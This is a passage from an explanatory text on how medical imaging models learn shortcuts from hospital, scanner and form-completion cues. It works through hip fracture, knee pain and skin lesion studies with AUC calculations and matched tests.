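|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient data | 0.79 |
| Hospital data | 0.89 |
| Image and patient data | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital data | 0.87 |
| Image, patient and hospital data | 0.91 |

The hospital data predicted hip fracture better than the image or the patient data did, although they contain no measurement of the patient's body. Adding the image to the hospital data did not improve the predictions.

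Adding the patient data to the hospital data appears to have lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. Extra information cannot harm an ideal predictor, so the drop probably comes from fitting many variables to only 572 training fractures, and differences of 0.02 deserve little weight here. Adding the image to the other two inputs did help. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) give the counts at each model's best threshold in the study's preprint. The model with patient and hospital data detected 185 of the 207 fractures with 1,424 false alarms, while the model that also had the image detected 172 with 853 false alarms.

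The four-cell formula for the image and the patient data gives

0.86 − 0.78 − 0.79 + 0.50 = −0.21.

The image alone raises the AUC by 0.28 above guessing, but adding it to the patient data raises the AUC by only 0.07. The upper limit of AUC lowers the interaction, as it did with the glaucoma data, so we cannot conclude from the smaller gain alone that the image mostly repeats the patient's age and history.

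A rough calculation estimates the AUC from combining the image and patient data if the two do not overlap. Suppose the image score and the patient score are unrelated among people with a fracture, and also among people without one, and that all the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Each AUC corresponds to a distance on the standard bell curve, 0.77 for the image and 0.81 for the patient data. The distance for the best combination is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.12, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.87. The observed AUC of 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 0.89) is consistent with the two inputs containing no overlapping information.

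The same calculation gives a different result for the image and the hospital data. The study reports only that adding the image to these data did not improve performance, so the table uses 0.89 as the joint AUC.

| Inputs | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and patient data | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 | 0.87 |
| Image and hospital data | 0.78 | 0.89 | about 0.89 | −0.28 | 0.93 |

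The joint model performs much worse here than it would if the inputs were unrelated, which suggests that they share information. This does not prove a shortcut, because both inputs may reflect the fracture itself. For example, a doctor may mark an order as a priority because the leg is visibly shortened and turned outwards, and the X-ray shows the displaced bone that causes this.

A small gain from adding patient data can also mean that the image already contains the same information. In *Effect of Patient Clinical Variables in Osteoporosis Classification Using Hip X-rays*, Yamamoto, Sukegawa and colleagues (2021) added age, sex and body mass index to a model that detects osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, from 1,699 hip X-rays. The AUC rose by 0.004. They call this effect large because it exceeded the variation between repeated training runs by a wide margin, and they describe the two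 inputs as synergistic. But they compared only the image model with the combined model, and calculating an interaction also requires results from patient data alone. All three variables are established risk factors for osteoporosis, so inferring them from the image is not necessarily a flaw in the model.

### Choosing patients who look alike on paper

To test whether the image model detected fractures or only the circumstances around them, Badgeley and colleagues built four smaller test sets and did not retrain the model. According to the preprint, each set contained the same 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without. For one set, they drew the comparison X-rays at random. For the other three, they picked the closest match for each fracture, using a score that averages the differences between two patients over the chosen variables, and used no comparison X-ray twice.

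| Comparison X-rays | AUC | Fractures flagged | Comparison X-rays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

The model flagged about three quarters of the fractures in every set because the fracture X-rays stayed the same. It raised more false alarms as the other patients more closely resembled the fracture patients in age, history and treatment. In the last set, its AUC was no better than guessing, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58.

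Matching on age and sex alone revealed almost nothing. An auditor who stopped there would have passed the model, and public X-ray collections often include only those two variables. Adding body mass index, pain and falls to the matching also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners, apparently because staff send patients who have fallen to particular machines. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be due as much to the scanner as to anything the patients reported.

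Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. That is the most natural reading, but matching also makes the task harder, because an elderly person who has just fallen is more difficult to tell from a fracture patient than a young outpatient is. Some of the matched variables may also be consequences of the fracture. For example, a patient with a broken hip often cannot turn the leg outwards for the frog-leg view, so matching on anything associated with the choice of view removes part of the fracture's own effect. Neither point easily explains a drop all the way to 0.52, since a model that detected the break in the bone would still have had that information after matching.

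The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the 411 X-rays in the last set came from only 186 patients and images of the same person resemble each other. A weak ability to detect fractures could have gone unnoticed.

A matched test also measures how one trained model performs, not how much information the images hold. Adding the image still reduced false alarms when the model already had the patient and hospital data, but the study does not establish why. One possible reason is that a regression given the scanner and the priority separately does not have to get them from the image, so it can weight the ten image numbers towards whatever they contain about the bone. Another is that the image filled gaps in the records, since the department was missing for about a third of the X-rays.

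### Counting a fall twice

In the earlier fever example, the doctor counted a symptom twice because the model had received it as an input. This double-counting can also happen when the model receives only an image.

Suppose 1,000 people come for a hip X-ray and 40 of them have a fracture, so the odds of a fracture are 1 to 24. A recent fall is on record for 24 of the 40 (60 per cent) and for 192 of the other 960 (20 per cent). By Bayes' rule, a fall multiplies the odds of a fracture by 60/20 = 3, and the absence of a fall multiplies them by 40/80 = 0.5. Suppose also that staff send everyone who has fallen to one scanner and everyone else to another, and that the model can detect only which scanner was used.

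| | Model's output | Doctor's estimate after adding the history |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who fell | 1 to 8 (11%) | 3 to 8 (27%) |
| Patient who did not fall | 1 to 48 (2%) | 1 to 96 (1%) |

The model's outputs are correct. Of the 216 people who fell, 24 have a fracture, which is 11 per cent. The doctor believes that the score describes the bone and applies the history a second time, which more than doubles the risk for one group and halves it for the other. The proper rule is

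odds after both = odds before × factor for the score × factor for the fall, given the score.

In this example the last factor is 1, because anyone who knows the score already knows whether the patient fell. In practice it is between 1 and 3. The doctor cannot calculate it without knowing how much of the score comes from the scanner.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with Naive Bayes, a method that multiplies pieces of evidence together as if they were independent. Combining the image model's score with the patient data this way gave an AUC of 0.84, which was better than using the patient data alone (0.79) but somewhat worse than training a single model on both (0.86). With the hospital data included, the AUCs were 0.90 for Naive Bayes, 0.87 without the image score and 0.91 for the single model.

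These small losses understate the problem, because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked. In the worked example, the doctor's estimates rank the patients exactly as the model does, so the AUC would not change, yet the estimated risk for a patient who fell is wrong by a factor of more than two. A doctor deciding whether to order an MRI scan after an unclear X-ray needs an accurate estimate of that risk.

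Radiologists do seem to make this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. The radiologists also gave the prediction too little weight, which would reduce the double counting but waste some of the real evidence. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance, but information about the patient's context did. In the 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

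*A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography* (2020) reports that an algorithm helped 34 physicians raise their median sensitivity from 95 to 99 per cent and their median specificity from 90 to 95 per cent. Doctors can evidently benefit from a hip fracture model, but sensitivity and specificity do not show whether the physicians judged the size of the risk correctly.

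Badgeley and colleagues argue that the overlap matters only when a person combines the score with other knowledge. They say a model that works alone can benefit from patient and hospital variables whether or not anyone knows it uses them. This holds only while the hospital keeps its routines, and if a change of scanner makes the shortcut fail, no doctor is there to notice. For models that assist a doctor, they suggest supplying the history openly as an input, so that the software can report how much of the estimated risk comes from the image and how much from the other data.

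### A hip fracture model that passed

The researchers ran the same matched test on a model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had built it from image data alone and described it in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). Two of its developers also took part in the Mount Sinai study. The model's AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and the fully matched one.

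| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Source of labels | Software reading radiologists' reports | Reports and surgical records, with doubtful cases reviewed by a radiologist |
| Image used | Whole X-ray, 299 × 299 pixels | Area around one hip, 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| What training adjusted | A regression on ten numbers | The whole network |
| AUC, random → fully matched | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

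The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Low resolution alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because Gale and colleagues also tried pre-trained networks that needed shrunken images, and these scored only 0.035 lower on their validation data. The number of fractures may matter more, since the Adelaide team had nearly 5,000 to train on and the Mount Sinai team had 572. Cropping to the hip may also have helped, because it removes the edges of the film, where markers tend to be. Hospital variables were also less strongly associated with fractures in Adelaide, so using them as a shortcut would have improved predictions less.

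The Adelaide test was also easier to pass because fewer variables were available for matching. The records did not include the exact scanner model, which was the variable easiest to predict from the Mount Sinai X-rays, so the test could not match on it.

The way Gale and colleagues prepared their images makes up for much of this. They cut each pelvic X-ray into two images, one for each hip, and most people with a hip fracture have broken only one. The two images share the scanner, the department, the patient's age and the fall, so a model that relied on any of these would flag the sound hip along with the broken one. With 348 fractures in the test set, it would raise hundreds of false alarms. At the stricter of its two thresholds, their model found 92 per cent of the fractures and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct, so about ten were false. Some sound hips were missing from the test because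 they contained metal implants, but far too few to explain such a low number.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) later tested the Adelaide model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford. The AUC remained high at 0.980, which is further evidence against a shortcut tied to one hospital. At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, however, the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, and its sensitivity fell from 95.5 to 75.0 per cent. It still ranked the patients almost perfectly, but its scores had shifted downwards. To catch 97.4 per cent of the fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. They judged the model unusable at Stanford without this local adjustment.

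The researchers also reviewed each of the model's errors in Adelaide. It was wrong on three of six X-rays of hips deformed by Paget's disease or other conditions, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but matching on age, falls or scanners would not have revealed this weakness, because it concerns the appearance of the bone.

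## Knee X-rays that predict what patients say about pain and diet

In the hip study, reported pain was one of the model's inputs. Two studies of knee X-rays instead used patients' reports as the label, and each trained a network to predict patients' questionnaire answers from the image alone. One study predicted knee pain, and the other predicted whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Both used the same collection of X-rays and the same type of network.

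### The Osteoarthritis Initiative

The Osteoarthritis Initiative, sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, followed 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Starting in 2004, staff X-rayed both knees at yearly visits. *Predicting Knee Osteoarthritis Severity from Radiographic Predictors* lists four clinical sites, in Rhode Island, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Maryland. The Maryland site was a joint centre of two universities, which is probably why some studies count five sites.

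Participants answered questions about their diet and about pain in each knee during everyday activities. The pain answers give a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). Radiologists graded the X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, the standard measure of how severe osteoarthritis looks. The grade is a poor guide to pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) found some people with severe pain in a grade 0 knee and others with no pain in a grade 4 knee.

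### Refried beans and beer

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They used ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The network's AUC was 0.63 for predicting which participants avoided refried beans and 0.73 for predicting which avoided beer.

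The researchers attributed these results to confounding by the clinical site, the X-ray equipment, and the patient's sex and race. In a related conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical site from the X-ray with over 95 per cent accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between sites.

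If a network recognises one yes-or-no trait perfectly and uses nothing else, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in how common the trait is between the two groups. For a network to reach 0.73 for beer from sex alone, women would have to make up, for example, 75 per cent of the people who avoid beer and 29 per cent of those who drink it. A network that combines sex with site, race and equipment can reach the same AUC with a smaller difference in each.

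Preprocessing the images did not solve the problem. Hill said the network could even learn the year of an X-ray, and that when the team stopped it from learning one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. Heat maps did not expose the error either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a critique of the language people use about AI, notes that the bean predictions came with spurious maps of the image areas used to make them.

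### A severity score learned from reported pain

Black participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative reported more knee pain than other participants, by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Earlier research had found that most of this gap remains among patients with the same X-ray grade, and had therefore suggested causes outside the knee, such as stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) considered whether the grade, which doctors had developed decades earlier in white British populations, might miss physical damage that causes pain in other patients.

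The researchers trained ResNet-18 to predict the pain score from the X-ray. They used 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 other people, where each observation is one knee at one visit. They also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other findings, such as bone spurs, to steer it towards medically meaningful features.

They measured how much of the racial gap in pain a severity score accounts for by fitting a regression that predicts reported pain from the score and the patient's race. The coefficient on race is the pain gap that remains between patients with the same score. They did the same for income (below $50,000 a year or not) and education (college graduate or not). They first converted the radiologists' grade to the pain scale to make the comparison fair.

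| | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap left after adjustment (10.6 points before) | 9.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of racial gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Share of income gap accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Share of education gap accounted for | 8% | 30% |

The network's score leaves 84 per cent of the variation in pain unexplained. Pierson and colleagues argue that the score can still be used to study group differences, because the aim is to explain the gap in pain between groups, not each person's pain.

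### The case for a real signal

Unlike diet, pain has a plausible cause inside the knee. That makes a real signal more likely, but it also makes a shortcut easier to overlook because the result doesn't seem absurd. The checks that Pierson and colleagues ran on the pain model are a better argument for it than plausibility.

They trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the score still explained 13 per cent of the variation in pain and 31 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 10 and 7 per cent for the grade. Artefacts from one site's equipment are unlikely to explain this result, because the network was not trained on images from the test site. As with the COVID-19 detectors, testing at a new site does not rule out reliance on cues such as the patient's sex.

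Next, the researchers adjusted for variables that might explain the score. Before adjustment, patients whose predicted pain was one point worse reported pain 0.94 points worse on average. This difference fell to 0.83 after adjustment for race, income and education, and to 0.77 after adjustment for a longer list that included the site, the visit, age, sex, body mass index, earlier knee injuries and smoking. If a model that predicts bean consumption used only site, sex, race and equipment, its predictions should add almost nothing to a regression that already contains those variables.

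The score is also closely related to visible osteoarthritis. The grade and the 18 other findings together explained 73 per cent of its variation, partly because the network had trained on those findings. But the score still predicted pain just as strongly after adjustment for all 19. It also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients, among non-Black patients, and within each income and education group.

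In a 2023 study, Hill and colleagues, from the same research group as the bean experiment, cropped each X-ray to a 140-millimetre square around one knee joint to keep their network from learning marks left by individual sites. The network explained 14 per cent of the variation in pain, nearly as much as Pierson and colleagues' network did with the wider image. Marks at the edge of the film are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the signal, although the cropped images still show the scanner's contrast and the size of the bones. The study is not an independent replication of the pain result, because it also used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

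### What adjusting for race cannot show

The adjustment for race shows that the score contains information about pain beyond the patient's race. It does not show that the 43 per cent comes from damage in the knee. The reason lies in how the regression divides the gap:

remaining gap = original gap − (pain per point of score × difference in average score between the groups).

The network's score reduced the gap by 4.5 points. Each point of the score corresponded to roughly 0.9 points of pain, so the network must have scored the knees of Black patients about five points worse on average. By the same calculation, the radiologists graded them only about one point worse. The dispute is over what the network detected to produce the other four points.

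A network that detects real damage and also recognises race could produce the published figures. A score that measures only knee damage might rate Black patients one point worse on average, as the grade does. If four points of predicted pain were then added for every Black patient, differences between patients of the same race would not change, so the score would predict pain as well as before, both within each group and after adjustment for race. But the share of the racial gap it accounts for would rise from 0.9/10.6 (8 per cent) to 4.5/10.6 (42 per cent).

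Another experiment by Pierson and colleagues limits this objection. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn directly that Black patients report more pain. Its score accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers conclude that a diverse sample helps the network learn about painful features that the grade misses. But a diverse sample also lets the network learn to recognise race and add pain accordingly, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The fifth accounted for without Black patients in training may also include some effect of body size or income, which affect pain among non-Black patients too.

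The MRI results are also open to both interpretations. For the 22 per cent of observations that included an MRI scan, the network's score accounted for 52 per cent of the racial gap, while a summary of radiologists' findings on the scans accounted for 2 per cent. MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray does not. Either the network found damage on the X-ray that the MRI readings missed, or much of what it found was not damage. The summary reduced each scan to ten yes-or-no findings, so it may have lost important detail.

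Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee the network used. When they covered small regions of an X-ray one at a time, the predicted pain changed most for regions around the joint. This is weak evidence about what the network used, because a network can also recognise sex or body size from the joint. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) object that the researchers assume causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

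Some descriptions of the result went further than the evidence. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the pain must be in the knee, since otherwise even AI could not have found it in an X-ray. In 2023, Hill and colleagues similarly called the predictable share of pain a lower bound on how much of it the structure of the knee can explain. Their group's own bean experiment undermines this inference, because the same reasoning would imply that the structure of the knee explains part of people's dislike of refried beans.

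Accuracy alone does not show whether a model has detected disease or learned a shortcut. Hill and colleagues' AUC for extreme pain was 0.78, not far above the 0.73 for avoiding beer. At the usual threshold, their extreme-pain model was right about 98 per cent of the time but identified only 5 of the 246 knees in extreme pain, and a model that never predicted extreme pain would have been right just as often. The checks on the pain model make it likely that the network detects some real osteoarthritis that the grade misses, but they do not establish how much of the racial gap this explains.

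### Testing the score on other patients

Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee is considered for joint replacement if the patient reports severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. When they replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled from 11 to 22 per cent. These patients may be missing an operation that would help them if the score reflects damage, but if it partly reflects who they are, some would have a joint replaced without getting relief. The researchers call this analysis speculative and say that their findings need validation in independent populations.

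*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one possible source, a collection of 503,261 knee X-rays of 83,011 patients from four hospitals. Forty per cent of the patients are Black. The collection also has pain scores from before and after joint replacement, which researchers could use to check whether patients with a high network score but a low grade improve after surgery, as they should if the network has found damage in the joint. This would not be a clean experiment, though, because it would include only patients whom surgeons chose to operate on.

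The pain data are also rougher than those of the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 during ordinary care, and Price and colleagues could not assign a score to the knee if the record said only "lower extremity". Software estimated the X-ray grades, and nobody systematically checked them on these images. A weaker result at Emory could therefore reflect poorer labels rather than a shortcut.

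### Reported pain beside the image

Some models take symptoms as an input. For example, *Deep Learning for Predicting Progression of Patellofemoral Osteoarthritis* (Bayramoglu, Englund and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that combines knee X-rays with demographic data and symptom assessments. The knee studies show that the image in such a model can act as a proxy for facts about the patient that also influence the symptom score.

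Giving a model the pain score does not ensure that the image contributes only what it shows about the joint. Pierson and colleagues found that the image added information to the pain score. Among people with equal pain at the start, a worsening of the network's score by one standard deviation raised the odds of severe pain at later visits by a factor of 1.5. But a single pain report is imprecise. According to Hill and colleagues, two scores from a participant of this age must differ by at least 20 points to rule out measurement error. Anything that indicates a person's usual level of pain, including income or race, will therefore improve predictions based on one report. The image could help in the same way, even if the network had learned nothing new about the joint.

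The simulated rule for surgery requires both reported pain and a high network score, and it risks the same double counting as in the hip example. If the network partly predicts the pain that is usual for people of the patient's race or income, the score repeats some of the information already in the patient's reported pain.

Using a different label does not necessarily help. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* (2026) combines X-rays with routine clinical data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and a similar American study to predict who will have a knee replaced. Whether a patient has surgery depends on access to care as well as on the condition of the knee. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients had 0.78 times the odds of knee surgery that other patients had, despite being in more pain. A model that recognises race from the X-ray could therefore become more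 accurate by predicting fewer operations for Black patients than for other patients with the same pain score.

A shortcut can also make two inputs appear to complement each other. Suppose one clinic asks patients about their pain at its worst and another asks about pain at rest, so a 6 out of 10 indicates severe disease only at the second clinic. A model that identifies the clinic from traces of the scanner in the image can interpret each 6 correctly, but it needs both the image and the pain score to do so. The four-cell formula could then give a positive interaction, just as it would if the model were using joint damage in the image to interpret the pain score. Testing the model at a clinic with the first clinic's scanner and the second clinic's question would distinguish these two explanations.

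## Skin lesion photographs with symptom answers and examiners' signs

In the knee studies, patients' answers served mainly as the label. In PAD-UFES-20, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, they are inputs, along with signs an examiner recorded. Many groups have used the collection to test whether such data improve diagnosis from a photograph. But the way the clinic filled in its forms also lets a model predict the diagnosis without any evidence from the skin or the symptoms.

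### How the records came about

*PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) describes 2,298 smartphone photographs of 1,373 patients. The patients attended a free treatment programme that the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil runs in 11 towns, most of them rural. Three of the six diagnoses are cancers: basal cell carcinoma (845 photographs), squamous cell carcinoma (192) and melanoma (52). The other three, classed as benign in the dataset, are actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage (730); naevus, or mole (244); and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth (235).

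Patients said whether the lesion itched, hurt, had bled, had grown or had changed. They also answered questions about smoking, alcohol, pesticides, earlier cancers, their parents' origins and the water supply at home. Examiners recorded signs including the lesion's two diameters and whether it was raised.

Up to three senior dermatologists examined each lesion. If they suspected cancer, medical students removed the lesion under the supervision of two senior plastic surgeons, and a laboratory examined the tissue. If the dermatologists agreed that the lesion was harmless, they did not request a biopsy. Senior medical students filled in the data from this appointment, so a student who asked whether a lesion had bled could already know what the dermatologists thought, and the patient could know that surgery would follow. The collection does not include answers from the same patients before the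 examination, which researchers would need to measure how much this knowledge changed the answers.

The laboratory confirmed every cancer, but only 24.4 per cent of the actinic keratoses, 24.6 per cent of the naevi and 6.4 per cent of the seborrhoeic keratoses. For about 79 per cent of the benign photographs, the label is the dermatologists' opinion. If they mistook a cancer for a harmless lesion, it is labelled benign, and when a model correctly identifies it as cancer, its answer is counted as an error.

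One field in the dataset records whether the lesion was biopsied. By the percentages above, the answer is yes for all 1,089 photographs of cancers and about 253 of the 1,209 photographs of benign lesions. This field alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.90. But it reflects the dermatologists' suspicion, so it would be useless to a doctor who has not yet decided on a biopsy. This is label leakage, meaning that the input contains information that exists only because someone had already formed a view on the diagnosis. *PRIMA* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining images with clinical records, excludes the biopsy field for this dataset.

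Excluding the field may not hide the decision completely, because surgeons often mark a lesion with ink before they remove it. Pacheco and colleagues deleted photographs in which ink or hair covered the whole lesion, but not those with smaller marks. In *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata*, Barua, Khan and colleagues (2026) made heat maps for a model while withholding more and more of the answers. The areas that influenced its output shifted from the lesion towards background hair and a surgical marker spot. They show this for only three lesions, so it is unclear how often ink affects a diagnosis.

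### Blank fields mean benign lesions

Wang and colleagues counted how often each field had no value, across 1,891 lesions.

| Field | Lesions without a value |
|---|---|
| Age, part of the body | 0% |
| Raised or not, itch, bleeding, pain | 0.1 to 0.4% |
| Change, growth | 20.2%, 20.5% |
| Sex, smoking, alcohol, pesticides, piped water, sewage system, skin cancer history, cancer history, skin type, both diameters | 37.65% each |
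| Mother's origin, father's origin | 41.8%, 42.1% |

Eleven fields are blank at exactly the same rate, so the same 712 lesions very likely lack all eleven. Staff probably skipped a whole block of the form for some lesions. Pacheco and colleagues attribute blanks to what the patient answered at the appointment, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because staff can measure a lesion without an answer from the patient.

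None of the studies discussed here reports whether these blanks are related to the diagnosis, but comparing their counts can show this. Wang and colleagues list 833 cancers and 1,058 benign lesions. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) removed all records without the patient's sex, which left all 833 cancers but only 346 benign lesions.

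| | Sex recorded | Sex blank | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 833 | 0 | 833 |
| Benign | 346 | 712 | 1,058 |

By these counts, every lesion with a blank in this field is benign. A rule that checks only whether the field is filled in has an AUC of

0.5 + 0.5 × 712/1,058 = 0.84.

For comparison, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained a neural network on the photographs alone and obtained an AUC of 0.72 for women and 0.76 for men. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they used only lesions with the sex recorded, and benign lesions may look more suspicious when staff completed the form than when they did not. The rule about blanks would score 0.5 on the lesions they used.

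Pedersen and colleagues also arrived at 1,179 lesions, about 29 per cent of them benign, which supports the table. But the two teams share members, so both may have made the same mistake when cleaning the data.

It is less clear whether the blanks also depend on biopsy status. Raumanns and colleagues write that they excluded lesions without a biopsy result, which would mean that all 346 remaining benign lesions had one. But the dataset paper's percentages allow for only about 253 photographs of biopsied benign lesions, and Pedersen and colleagues reached the same total of 1,179 without mentioning a biopsy filter. Of the 1,494 photographs with the sex recorded, 405 must show benign lesions, and at least 152 of those 405 must show lesions that were not biopsied. Staff may have completed the form for every patient due to have surgery and for some others.

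A direct test would take little effort. Researchers would replace every value with 1 and every blank with 0, train a simple classifier on these 21 numbers, and test it on different patients. The blanks for growth and change might raise the AUC above 0.84. A multimodal model should do clearly better than this classifier, and it should keep its advantage when tested only on lesions with complete forms. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) describes a comparable check for leaks in the image file headers of mammography collections, done before anyone trains a model.

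### Why dropping incomplete records is a poor remedy

A model can detect a missing value however the software encodes it. Barua and colleagues encode an unanswered question as a block of zeros, and Wang and colleagues state in words that the value is unknown. Deleting all incomplete records removes the shortcut, but it also removes two thirds of the benign lesions and so raises the share of cancers from 44 to 71 per cent.

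A model trained on the remaining records will overestimate the risk of cancer. The complete records contain 2.4 cancers for every benign lesion, compared with 0.8 in the whole collection, so the odds of cancer are about three times too high. If the deleted lesions looked like the benign ones that remained, a lesion given a 50 per cent chance of being cancer would have a true chance of about 25 per cent at this clinic. As in the hip example, the error would not show up in the AUC. Developers would do better to fill in the eleven fields for every patient, or to keep all the patients and leave those fields out of the model.

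### An eye dataset where blanks reveal the country

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their method could tell fungal from bacterial infections in 1,827 patients with an infected cornea. In India, 83 per cent of the 1,251 patients had a fungal infection, while in the United States 84 per cent of the 576 patients had a bacterial one. The Indian records were nearly complete for symptoms such as pain and redness, but about half of the American records had no value for them. A missing value for redness therefore makes it more likely that the patient was in the United States and had a bacterial infection. The model could also infer this without the missing values, because geography was one of its 37 inputs.

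Answering "fungal" for every patient in India and "bacterial" for every patient in the United States would be correct in 83.0 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues' full model was correct in 86.0 per cent, and a model using only the photographs in 81.0 per cent. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 85.2 per cent for all patients together, but 73.3 per cent within India and 74.4 per cent within the United States. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap suggests location bias.

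The researchers had removed the names of microorganisms and all laboratory results from the records, which prevents explicit leaks, but the records still included the patient's country. Where a patient lives can be sound evidence about an infection, but it doesn't help a doctor at a single hospital, where nearly all patients live in the same country.

### Photographs alone, forms alone and both

Studies of PAD-UFES-20 usually report balanced accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly within each of the six diagnoses, averaged across them. Guessing gives 16.7 per cent. Pacheco and Krohling, who helped create the dataset, published an early study combining photographs with clinical data in 2020. Pedersen and colleagues, whose own scores from photographs alone were lower, remarked that the clinical data might have given good results without any images. In 2021, Pacheco and Krohling presented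 a new way to combine photographs and clinical data. According to Barua and colleagues, it raised balanced accuracy by at least 8.2 percentage points over photographs alone with each of five image networks.

*Transformer-based interpretable multi-modal data fusion for skin lesion classification* (Cheslerean-Boghiu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023) used only complete records. It reports average sensitivity over the six diagnoses, which is the same measure under another name. In the table, "form" means the patient's answers together with the examiner's signs.

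| Study | Division into training and test data | Photograph only | Form only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues | Complete records, 35% for testing | 62.5% | not reported | 69.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five parts, divided by patient | 67.1% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Barua and colleagues | 15% for testing, divided by patient | 67.3% | 62.8% | 82.1% |

The two 2026 studies report similar results for the photographs but very different results for the form. Wang and colleagues conclude from their figures that the image provides the main diagnostic signal. However, their form-only model was correct for 30.9 per cent of lesions, while always answering "basal cell carcinoma" would be correct for 34.5 per cent. Barua and colleagues obtained a much better result from the same 21 fields, so the low figure reflects the model more than the information in the answers.

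Blanks could explain much of that low figure. Suppose a rule predicts melanoma whenever the sex is recorded, and otherwise predicts whichever benign diagnosis has the most blanks. It would find all the melanomas and at least 67 per cent of the lesions with that benign diagnosis, giving a balanced accuracy between 28 and 33 per cent. Barua and colleagues' 62.8 per cent is far higher, so their model probably used the content of the answers too.

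Cheslerean-Boghiu and colleagues provide better evidence that the form's content helps, because their model saw only complete records and so could not learn from blanks. Adding the form raised balanced accuracy by 7.2 points. The largest gains were for actinic keratosis, where the share of lesions recognised rose from 59 to 73 per cent, and squamous cell carcinoma, where it rose from 25 to 39 per cent. But the gain depended on how the researchers combined the inputs, and with another method the form slightly lowered balanced accuracy, from 60.3 per cent for that method's image network to 59.4 per cent. These results do not show that the answers would be equally useful if students had asked for them before the dermatologists gave their opinion.

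The method of combination mattered in Barua and colleagues' study as well. With the same image network and the same form, three methods reached 75.8, 79.0 and 82.1 per cent. That spread is larger than the whole benefit of the form in Wang and colleagues' study. The four-cell formula gives

82.1 − 67.3 − 62.8 + 16.7 = −31.3 points

for Barua and colleagues' best method, and −16.8 points for Wang and colleagues. In the first case, the inputs could not have added up fully, since that would require a balanced accuracy of 113 per cent. In the second, full addition would have given 89 per cent, so either the inputs overlap or the joint model failed to use everything in them.

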